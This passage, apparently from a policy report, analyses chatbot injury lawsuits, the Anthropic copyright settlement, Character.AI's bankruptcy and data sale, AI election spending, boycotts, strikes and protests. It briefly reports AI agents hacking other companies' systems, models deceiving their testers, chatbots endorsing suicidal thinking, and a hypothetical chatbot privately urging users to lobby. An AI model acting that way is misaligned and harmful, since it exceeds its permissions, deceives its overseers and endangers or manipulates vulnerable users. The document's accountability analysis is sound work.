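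Her case produced the most important early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. Futurism noted that technology companies prefer to see what they make as a service, like electricity. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Conway also kept Google and Character.AI's founders in the case, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement by the Center for Humane Technology, which supported Garcia.

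Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and no appeals court reviewed this one. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). By then the company had added links to mental health help and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but senators were also investigating the company.

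OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant.

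In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the Raines' suit with others in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve cases at that point, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety tests. Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

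Coordination can make a case worth taking by spreading its costs. If experts and documents cost $2.4 million, no family's lawyer could justify paying that alone for the $500,000 expected fee in the earlier example. Split among twelve cases, the cost is $200,000 each. Lawyers who join later can also use evidence that the first ones uncovered, so law firms free ride to some extent too.

OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT and that the company's liability is limited, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the decision was about overlap with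 a state court case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). It didn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

Attorneys general have also sued AI companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging that it collected personal data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, according to a video linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

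### The social media verdicts

Lawsuits against social media companies are further along and test similar claims about harmful design. The Miami Herald reported the two jury awards below. The accounts of the later events come from MediaPost (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), the Associated Press (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), Law360 (*Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*), and Constantin (*Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).

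| Who sued | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A young user, in Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube | $6 million in March 2026; the judge let the verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July |
| The state of New Mexico | Meta | $375 million in March 2026 |
| A Florida teenager | Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap | The other three settled; the teenager dropped the case against Meta days before a July trial |
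| Four school districts | Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok | A California appeals court refused to revive their negligence and nuisance claims |

Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, together earn more than $50 billion in profit each quarter, so the $6 million Los Angeles verdict equals about 15 minutes of their profit. The verdict matters mainly because thousands of similar claims were waiting, and lawyers on both sides use early verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. New Mexico won more than 60 times as much by suing over harm to many young users at once.

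Critics think the juries got it wrong. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) said experts reject the science behind the addiction claims. It also argued that plaintiffs' lawyers had relabeled editorial choices about other people's posts as design defects, which let them avoid Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what users publish.

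That objection is weaker for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies. OpenAI's model, for example, wrote the messages that Adam Raine received from ChatGPT.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest AI settlement came from a lawsuit that three writers filed against Anthropic in 2024 for using copyrighted books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the training itself was lawful fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs.

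The money was for copyright owners, so an author and a publisher would often split it. Books qualified only if they were in the pirate libraries Anthropic had downloaded and met copyright registration rules. Authors got nothing for other books, even if Anthropic had trained Claude on them.

Copyright law made this an unusually easy class action. Anthropic's own downloads showed which books it had copied. The law also sets damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, so authors didn't have to prove their financial losses. If a jury had awarded the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion. A legislature could give parents similar leverage by setting a fixed penalty for each minor to whom a company offers an untested chatbot.

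But the settlement paid for past copying and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It didn't require safer models or stop Anthropic from training on books it had bought.

### Why a good case can fail

A family has to show that a chatbot probably caused the harm. If heavy users are R times as likely to suffer it as similar people who don't use the product, and the product really is responsible for the difference, the chance that it caused a typical heavy user's case is roughly

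(R − 1)/R

Heavy smokers are about 20 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer, which implies a 95 percent chance that smoking caused a given heavy smoker's cancer. If using a chatbot made suicide 1.5 times as likely, the chance that it caused a given user's suicide would be 33 percent, below the "more likely than not" standard in civil trials. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the increase in risk yet. Families have one advantage over smokers, because a saved conversation can show what the chatbot told a particular child shortly before the child died.

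Florida's tobacco cases suggest how plaintiffs could avoid having to prove a company's conduct again in every trial. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court broke up a class of smokers and threw out a $145 billion award, but let class members rely on the first jury's findings about the companies' conduct. Thousands then sued individually, and many won. A first trial over a chatbot could similarly establish how the company designed and tested it, leaving each family to prove only the facts specific to its own case.

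Many families may never reach a jury because the terms of service send disputes to *arbitration*, a private hearing with no jury, and often ban class actions. One mother told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. Courts often let minors cancel contracts, so parents have a way to fight these terms.

Companies also raise speech and immunity defenses. Conway was not prepared to treat chatbot output as protected speech at that stage of Garcia's case. In another case, a federal judge told social media companies that predictive algorithms for choosing content aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Appeals courts may disagree. Section 230 remains a strong defense when the harmful material comes from somebody else. Google used it to defeat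 a proposed class action over scam apps in its store, though the judge allowed the plaintiffs to revise their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

Settlements can bring back the free-rider problem. Suppose a company offers a family $5 million if its internal files stay secret and $3 million if the family can publish them. Publication might protect other children, but the family alone would give up $2 million to make it happen. Nobody should blame them for taking the larger offer, and their lawyer has a duty to tell them about it. Attorneys general don't face the same choice, since they already represent the public. Legislatures can also help by banning settlements that hide a danger to the public.

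### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Lawsuits were only part of the cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators as causes. The article also cites figures from the news site 404 Media showing that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August.

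In early December, Character.AI said it had chosen bids of more than $32 million for its platform and $20 million from Disney for a license and some legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The court had set a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8. The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)), which generally means that a family with an old claim can't pursue the buyer and has to seek payment from the bankrupt company's remaining money.

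The bankruptcy also put children's conversations up for sale. Attorneys general said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, DC, had asked for nine conditions on any sale, but an early version of the contract omitted all of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale.

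The terms announced in December excluded the accounts and data of users under 18. The attorneys general may deserve some credit for that, but the buyer would still get models that minors' conversations may have helped to train. Jones pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. In 2022, for example, a weight-loss company had to delete algorithms it had built with young children's information.

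A chatbot company may be unable to pay damages, so families can also sue a wealthier company that helped build the product, as Garcia did with Google. A law could require chatbot companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check safety before a child is hurt.

### Could discovery help prevent a catastrophe?

Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control usually can't sue yet. Federal courts generally award damages only for an injury that has already happened, and they order a defendant to stop only when a future injury is imminent. Plaintiffs would have trouble proving that the danger is imminent while experts disagree about whether it is five years away or doesn't exist.

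Suing might be pointless after a catastrophe, because the company may be unable to pay for the damage and, if everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have to be careful.

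People already harmed by AI could, by suing, obtain company files that also bear on larger dangers. The families suing OpenAI have a reason to ask who tested ChatGPT, who objected to its release, and what executives did about the objections. The same executives may decide whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

A company that an AI agent has hacked would be an even better plaintiff. In an August 2026 post on Techdirt's *negligence* page, Mike Masnick described OpenAI's tools hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's admission that its own models had done something similar. A federal appeals court had just ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, rather than the AI agent, does the "accessing," but it is harder to decide which person. A hacked company could sue and ask directly why the developer failed to contain its model. But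 the victim may also be the developer's customer or partner and prefer to settle privately.

Shareholders are a third possibility now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. If a company told investors that its safeguards worked while its own tests showed otherwise, investors who lost money could sue for fraud. In these cases, federal law usually delays discovery until the judge decides whether the claim is strong enough to continue.

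Courts can sometimes get information quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Company-wide safety files are much harder to get, because they cover many subjects unrelated to any one plaintiff and the company's lawyers will claim that some are trade secrets or confidential legal advice.

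The public may not see the files even if the plaintiff gets them. Suppose a suit has a 60 percent chance of surviving dismissal, then a 50 percent chance of obtaining an important safety document, a 30 percent chance of avoiding a secret settlement, and a 40 percent chance that the judge makes the document public. The chance that the public sees the document is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 3.6 percent. If an attorney general refuses to settle without publication, as Humphrey did in Minnesota, and this raises the combined chance of the last two steps from 12 to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 24 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a safety group should put more effort into persuading an attorney general than into finding another private plaintiff.

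Delay is a bigger problem in lawsuits over AI than it was in those over tobacco. Cigarettes changed little between Mississippi's lawsuit and the 1998 settlement. Garcia's case took two years from filing to dismissal, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A test result may be out of date before anyone outside the company reads it. Evidence that managers ignored warnings would stay useful longer, especially if the same managers were still in charge.

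A safety group can help with a lawsuit without filing one. It can give an attorney general a short list of documents to request, such as failed containment tests, reports of models deceiving their testers, and messages about release deadlines. It can also pay for a searchable archive, because people can't find the right document in 40 million pages without one. The group should ask for the test results and records of what executives did about them, with sensitive details removed, including anything that would help people build a biological weapon or steal a model.

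## Pressing a better-funded industry: elections, boycotts, strikes and protest

An attorney general who demands an AI company's safety files may anger donors, and so may a legislator who votes for compulsory audits. Officials and executives are more likely to agree if refusing also costs them something. Let p be the chance that campaigners carry out a threat, H the harm it would do to the target, and C the cost of giving in. A target who weighs only these costs should give in if

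p × H > C

Suppose a chatbot company sees a 10 percent chance of a boycott that would cost it $300 million. Its expected loss is $30 million, so it should accept a $5 million testing program to avert the boycott. It should still refuse to halt a training run worth $5 billion, because campaigners would need to threaten an expected loss more than 160 times as large.

Participants pay a price too, and campaigners need some way to tell whether the pressure worked. These are judgments about typical cases:

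| Tactic | Cost to the target | Cost to each participant | Sign that it moved a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and visits to legislators | A few votes at the next election | Minutes for an email, a morning for a visit | Legislators vote differently from similar colleagues whom nobody contacted |
| Election spending | Possibly a seat | Money, mostly from large donors | Politicians who were not targeted change their positions |
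| Boycott | Sales and reputation | Inconvenience | The company changes the policy that boycotters named |
| Strike | Lost output | Wages | The contract includes a term the employer had refused |
| Refusal by AI company staff | Delay and lost expertise | A job and often valuable shares | The company drops a project or postpones a release |
| Protest | Bad publicity | An afternoon, sometimes an arrest | A legislator schedules a hearing or introduces a bill |

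### Does contacting legislators change their votes?

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher, ran one of the few direct tests of whether contacting legislators increases their support for a bill. He randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would get emails from members of groups that supported a smoke-free workplace bill. He reported in 2009 that the emails substantially increased support for it. Bergan and Richard Cole later had constituents telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance of a yes vote by about 12 percentage points.

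Legislators can easily notice a few emails in New Hampshire, where each of the 400 House members represents about 3,500 people and earns $100 a year. But a member of Congress has about 760,000 constituents and a staff to sort the mail. Each experiment also covered only one bill, and the Michigan bill threatened no major industry.

AI may also make emails less persuasive. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,000 state legislators more than 30,000 emails, some written by students and the rest by the AI model GPT-3. The response rate for the AI-written emails was less than 2 percentage points lower. Once legislators realize that one person can use AI to produce a thousand convincing letters, they have good reason to give more weight to a constituent who visits.

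### How much does money matter?

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so the money partly canceled out. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

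But existing policy may already reflect what rich groups won years earlier, so the weak link doesn't mean money is harmless. The advantage of defending existing policy works against AI campaigners when they ask for compulsory audits, but it helped them in 2025, when they only had to stop Congress from overriding state laws.

In a 2014 paper, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page analyzed 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policies. After accounting for what wealthy Americans and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on which policies the government adopted. Mass-membership groups had some influence, but roughly half as much as business groups.

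Critics, including Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the questions in the data. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time. Average citizens may therefore often get what they want because richer people want it too, rather than through power of their own. The finding on mass-membership groups is the most useful one for AI campaigners, because it suggests that organizing gives people influence that favorable polls don't.

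*The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a 2010 review by Amenta, Caren and colleagues, divides lawmaking into four stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the bill, passing it and carrying it out. Protest has the most influence at the first stage. At later stages, what helps a movement attract people can hinder it. For example, a slogan that draws people to a march doesn't help a committee define a frontier model.

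Most of the studies that Amenta and colleagues reviewed found that movements had influence, but most also covered the largest movements. Researchers still disagreed about whether an ordinary movement matters much, and some movements had provoked repression instead of reform. AI groups are much smaller than the labor or civil rights movements, so those movements' successes may not carry over.

### The two sides in the 2026 elections

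Leading the Future, the largest AI election network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In April the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

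Public First, the main network on the other side, favors stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to the related nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. That condition has limited effect if the gift frees other donors' money for campaigning.

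The gap between the two sides' spending was smaller than the gap between their available funds. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups had spent over $29 million directly on candidates by late October, while AI-skeptic groups had spent $21 million. Stan gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The counts used different dates and definitions, so their totals don't match.

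Early results were mixed. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an advertisement in Texas that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) covers Public First's early races, and Transformer kept a tracker of primary results. The table also uses general election results from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

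| Race | Money | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th district, Republican primary | Leading the Future: about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober | Gober won | The Texas Tribune |
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly | Axios, Transformer |
| Illinois 2nd and 8th, Democratic primaries | AI super PACs backed one candidate in each | Lost in the 2nd, won in the 8th | Transformer |
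| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher | Stan |
| South Carolina Senate, November | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews | Stan |
| Ohio Senate, November | AI-skeptic groups spent more against Jon Husted, a Republican, than against anyone else | Husted lost to Sherrod Brown | Rouhandeh, White |

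Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network defeated a critic without gaining an ally. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future was more cautious after that, spending about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most backing Graham, and Andrews attacked Graham over the money with the nickname "Data Center Darline." According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

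### Did the money change any results?

A super PAC's win rate is nearly useless as evidence of its influence. A super PAC that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50 percent chance can expect 43 wins out of 50, or 86 percent, without changing a single vote.

The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which Leading the Future resembles, did this. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If each competitive race had been a coin flip, it would have had about a 41 percent chance of winning at least 10.

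AI groups also had reason to back likely winners, since a representative in a safe seat can still be grateful for the help. Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in reliably Republican districts, and Donald Trump had already endorsed two of them, according to Fox News. The money could still have mattered in their contested primaries. But Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October.

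Losing the competitive races doesn't prove that the money backfired, because donors rush to help allies in trouble. A late October poll had Graham tied with Andrews at 48 percent. Without Leading the Future's money, she might have lost by more. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and most of the Republicans whom either AI camp backed in the closest races lost. Ohio is an even poorer test of AI money, because crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate.

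*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats, but that doesn't show how many votes it moved. A group could get better evidence by choosing 40 similar state legislative districts, advertising in 20 of them picked at random, and comparing the results. With so few districts, the test could detect only a large effect, but it would still be more informative than another list of winning candidates.

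The networks may care less about one seat than about frightening other politicians. Molly White, who tracks the spending, made this point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), before the Bores primary. The test is whether legislators who watched the race later drop their support for AI bills. If they conclude from New York that sponsoring a safety law attracts $8 million in hostile advertising, Leading the Future's spending may have worked. But they may refuse the group's help if they remember "Data Center Darline."

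Safety campaigners with little money can encourage the second reaction by publishing who paid for a candidate's advertisements and asking about it at a local meeting. This makes industry money politically riskier to accept, and a few volunteers can do it.

### Boycotts

In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, at first over Brockman's donation to a pro-Trump super PAC and immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. It grew quickly at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. The government had just broken with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 28, Americans deleted ChatGPT's mobile app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower, an app-data company. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

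Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added contract language against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The company had changed a decision that the boycotters named, but journalists and its own staff were also criticizing the deal, and nobody can say how much each group contributed.

The boycott's size is also uncertain. By early March QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only shared a message. A one-day jump in deletions doesn't show how many people stayed away. If all the claimed participants had canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year. By the earlier arithmetic, that loss would be enough to win a testing program but far too small to win a halt on frontier models.

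Boycotts may work more by threatening a company's reputation than by reducing its sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies and concluded that they get results mostly through the press coverage they attract. A boycott therefore needs a simple accusation that reporters can repeat, and a company that cares what its customers think.

Boycotters who left ChatGPT for Claude moved their money from one frontier developer to another. This can reward the company with better policies, so boycotts suit issues on which companies differ, such as age checks or limits on military use. They are much less suited to slowing the whole industry, unless people stop using its products altogether. Few people who rely on a chatbot at work would quit for a benefit shared by everyone else.

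### Strikes

Strikers have more leverage when their employer can't replace them and loses money every day they're out. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Automation was one of the main disputes, and they later won limits on it in their contract. Video game performers struck for nearly a year over AI and other terms before settling in 2025, and Hollywood writers also won their AI rules by striking.

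AI can weaken the strikes that people call against it. If a strike would normally cost an employer L dollars a day and AI can do a fraction a of the strikers' work, the daily cost falls to

(1 − a) × L

A strike that would have cost an employer $1 million a day costs only $400,000 if AI can do 60 percent of the work. Workers in occupations exposed to AI therefore have a reason to bargain early, while employers still need them.

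Most strikers, like members of the Hollywood unions, also work for employers who can't grant demands about frontier models. The general walkout in October 2026 had the same problem, because people who left work mainly hurt their own employers. The walkout could still attract attention, so it resembled a protest more than a strike.

### Employees of AI companies

Researchers at frontier developers are much better placed to organize than parents or consumers. They are few, they already meet at work, and a company would struggle to replace many of them quickly. They are close to what Olson called an intermediate group, in which each member notices whether the others take part.

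Google employees used this leverage in 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it took on other military work in later years.

OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive within five days. But they were defending their boss, and many stood to profit from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Owning those shares would also give them a reason not to threaten a walkout over safety.

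During the 2026 Pentagon dispute, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, so managers can more easily ignore a letter. According to Brookings, rank-and-file employees of the large AI companies also organized the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations to counter the industry's election spending.

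One person who quits may attract attention without slowing the company. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity, PauseAI volunteers in Britain organized an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. But losing one researcher probably did Anthropic little harm.

A conditional pledge could turn individual objections into a collective threat. Suppose 300 researchers would each lose $1 million in shares by resigning, so few would do it alone. They could sign a confidential promise to resign if the company releases a model that failed a named safety test, but only if at least 150 colleagues sign too. Nobody would have to resign alone, and the company would risk losing at least half the group at once.

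Such a pledge would need legal advice and a trusted person outside the company to hold the names. It would also need to come soon, because managers will have less to fear from a walkout if AI systems take over more of the research.

Employees may disagree about whether quitting helps. Someone who stays can object in meetings and refuse particular tasks, while someone who leaves can speak more freely but may be replaced by someone less cautious. Employees who together refuse to work on one unsafe release avoid some of this difficulty, because they keep their jobs unless the company fires them.

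### Protest

AI safety protests in early 2026 were small. PauseAI's February march in London drew about 300 people, and the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred, Transformer reported. Protests of this size do almost no direct damage to a frontier developer, but they can produce photographs and news coverage and give organizers a list of people willing to give up their time.

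The best evidence that protest can change votes comes from the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so the comparison worked almost like a random experiment. In the dry places, more people protested, Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively.

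The Tea Party had friendly television coverage and local groups that kept working after the rallies. AI safety groups could build similar local groups. If 200 people attend a march and 40 of them later visit a legislator, the march has probably achieved more than its turnout suggests. It may achieve little if nobody collects the marchers' names.

Organizers also have to choose where to hold protests. A crowd of 200 outside an AI company puts pressure on its staff and reputation, but its executives don't answer to voters. The same crowd would be harder to ignore outside the district office of an undecided legislator. The protesters could ask for one hearing, since protest seems to work best early in the lawmaking process.

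### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours they also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

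The suspect in the firebombing had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Other people who work on AI safety also quickly condemned it, but many social media users joked about or praised it, according to Transformer.

Trying to burn down someone's home is wrong even if it helps a cause, and the evidence suggests that violence usually harms the cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. Violence started by protesters shifted attention toward crime and disorder, and Wasow estimated that it moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968.

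Other research is more mixed. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. In experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reading about a group with radical tactics made people more favorable to a moderate group in the same movement. Some activists might take these findings as a reason to welcome extremists.

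Neither finding is a good basis for predicting the effects of an attack on an executive. The Los Angeles riot followed the acquittal of police officers after millions had watched video of them beating Rodney King, while few Americans share the fear of extinction that motivates some AI activists. The experiments measured opinions about fictional or unfamiliar groups, but a real attack can link a moderate group to a crime. An attack also gives companies a reason to keep more information secret and makes schools and churches less willing to lend activists a room.

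Critics of a popular movement can argue that telling angry people AI may kill everyone will lead some of them to violence. Transformer's article argues in reply that decades of climate activism, which also warned of catastrophe, did not lead to the attacks on oil executives that this argument predicts. Organizing may also reduce the danger by giving frightened people something lawful to do. That is plausible, but one comparison can't establish it, and some people who fear AI expect a disaster within a few years, which may make them more desperate than climate activists.

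A safety group should therefore plan for the risk of violence. It can ban threats and home addresses from its forums, assign moderators to read the posts, and decide in advance when to call the police. Leaders should describe the danger of AI without suggesting that violence is a reasonable response. They should also tell members to talk to any friend who sends a frightening message, and to get help.

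### How industries fight back

Tobacco companies often worked through groups with more sympathetic names. In 1993 Philip Morris paid the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which recruited smokers in bars and bowling alleys and claimed up to three million members. The next year Philip Morris led the funding for a California ballot measure, Proposition 188, through a committee called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. The measure would have replaced stronger local rules with a weaker state law. Voters found out who was behind it, and about 71 percent voted no.

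Some of the AI industry's conduct is similar, but the parallel fails in several places.

| Tactic | Tobacco | AI | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic front | National Smokers Alliance | OpenAI's California child-safety coalition | A state filing named OpenAI as the sponsor |
| Weaker law that blocks stronger ones | Proposition 188 | Leading the Future's national rulebook | The network campaigns for this openly |
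| Doubt about the science | The industry's research council funded work that kept doubt alive | No comparable program has come to light | AI executives themselves warn of severe dangers |
| Hard-to-trace money | Payments to restaurant groups and other allies | More than $30 million through new Delaware corporations | Groups favoring regulation have undisclosed donors too |
| Legal pressure on critics | R.J. Reynolds subpoenaed researchers who had studied children's recognition of Joe Camel | OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits in 2025 | OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk and said it wanted to know if he funded them |

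The Delaware figure comes from Sledge's analysis, as reported by Bot Mutiny. A watchdog group alleged that Leading the Future's use of the corporations broke federal disclosure rules. On the other side, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that the source of funding for Public First's election spending was still undisclosed when the tracker appeared. Campaigners who demand disclosure from the industry will be more convincing if their allies disclose their own donors first.

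The tobacco companies were also more united than AI companies are. They sold similar products and mostly opposed the same rules, while AI companies fund both sides of the election fight. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money, so not all of it was given to oppose regulation.

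AI has no known equivalent to the tobacco industry's campaign against science, but this is only weak reassurance, because outsiders learned the full extent of that campaign only when lawsuits opened the companies' files. Unlike cigarette companies, AI developers publish some alarming test results, but only their employees know what they leave out.

Ride-hailing companies may be a better guide than tobacco companies to how AI companies could fight back. In 2015 New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of Uber's fleet. Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers long waits under the proposal and invited them to email the city. The mayor dropped the plan within days. Five years later, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. They sent messages to customers and drivers through their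 apps, and almost 59 percent of voters approved the measure.

Many of Uber's customers did want shorter waits, so they were more than a front group. A chatbot company could similarly tell users that a safety bill would take away a feature they like, and offer to write to their senator for them. It could tailor this message to each user in a private conversation, which campaigners would find hard to see or answer.

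Campaigners should ask for a rule on political messaging by chatbots and their developers before they need it. The rule could require a chatbot to say when its developer has a stake in a political question, and require the developer to publish any message asking users to lobby. Users could still oppose a safety law, and their representatives would know who had asked them to write.
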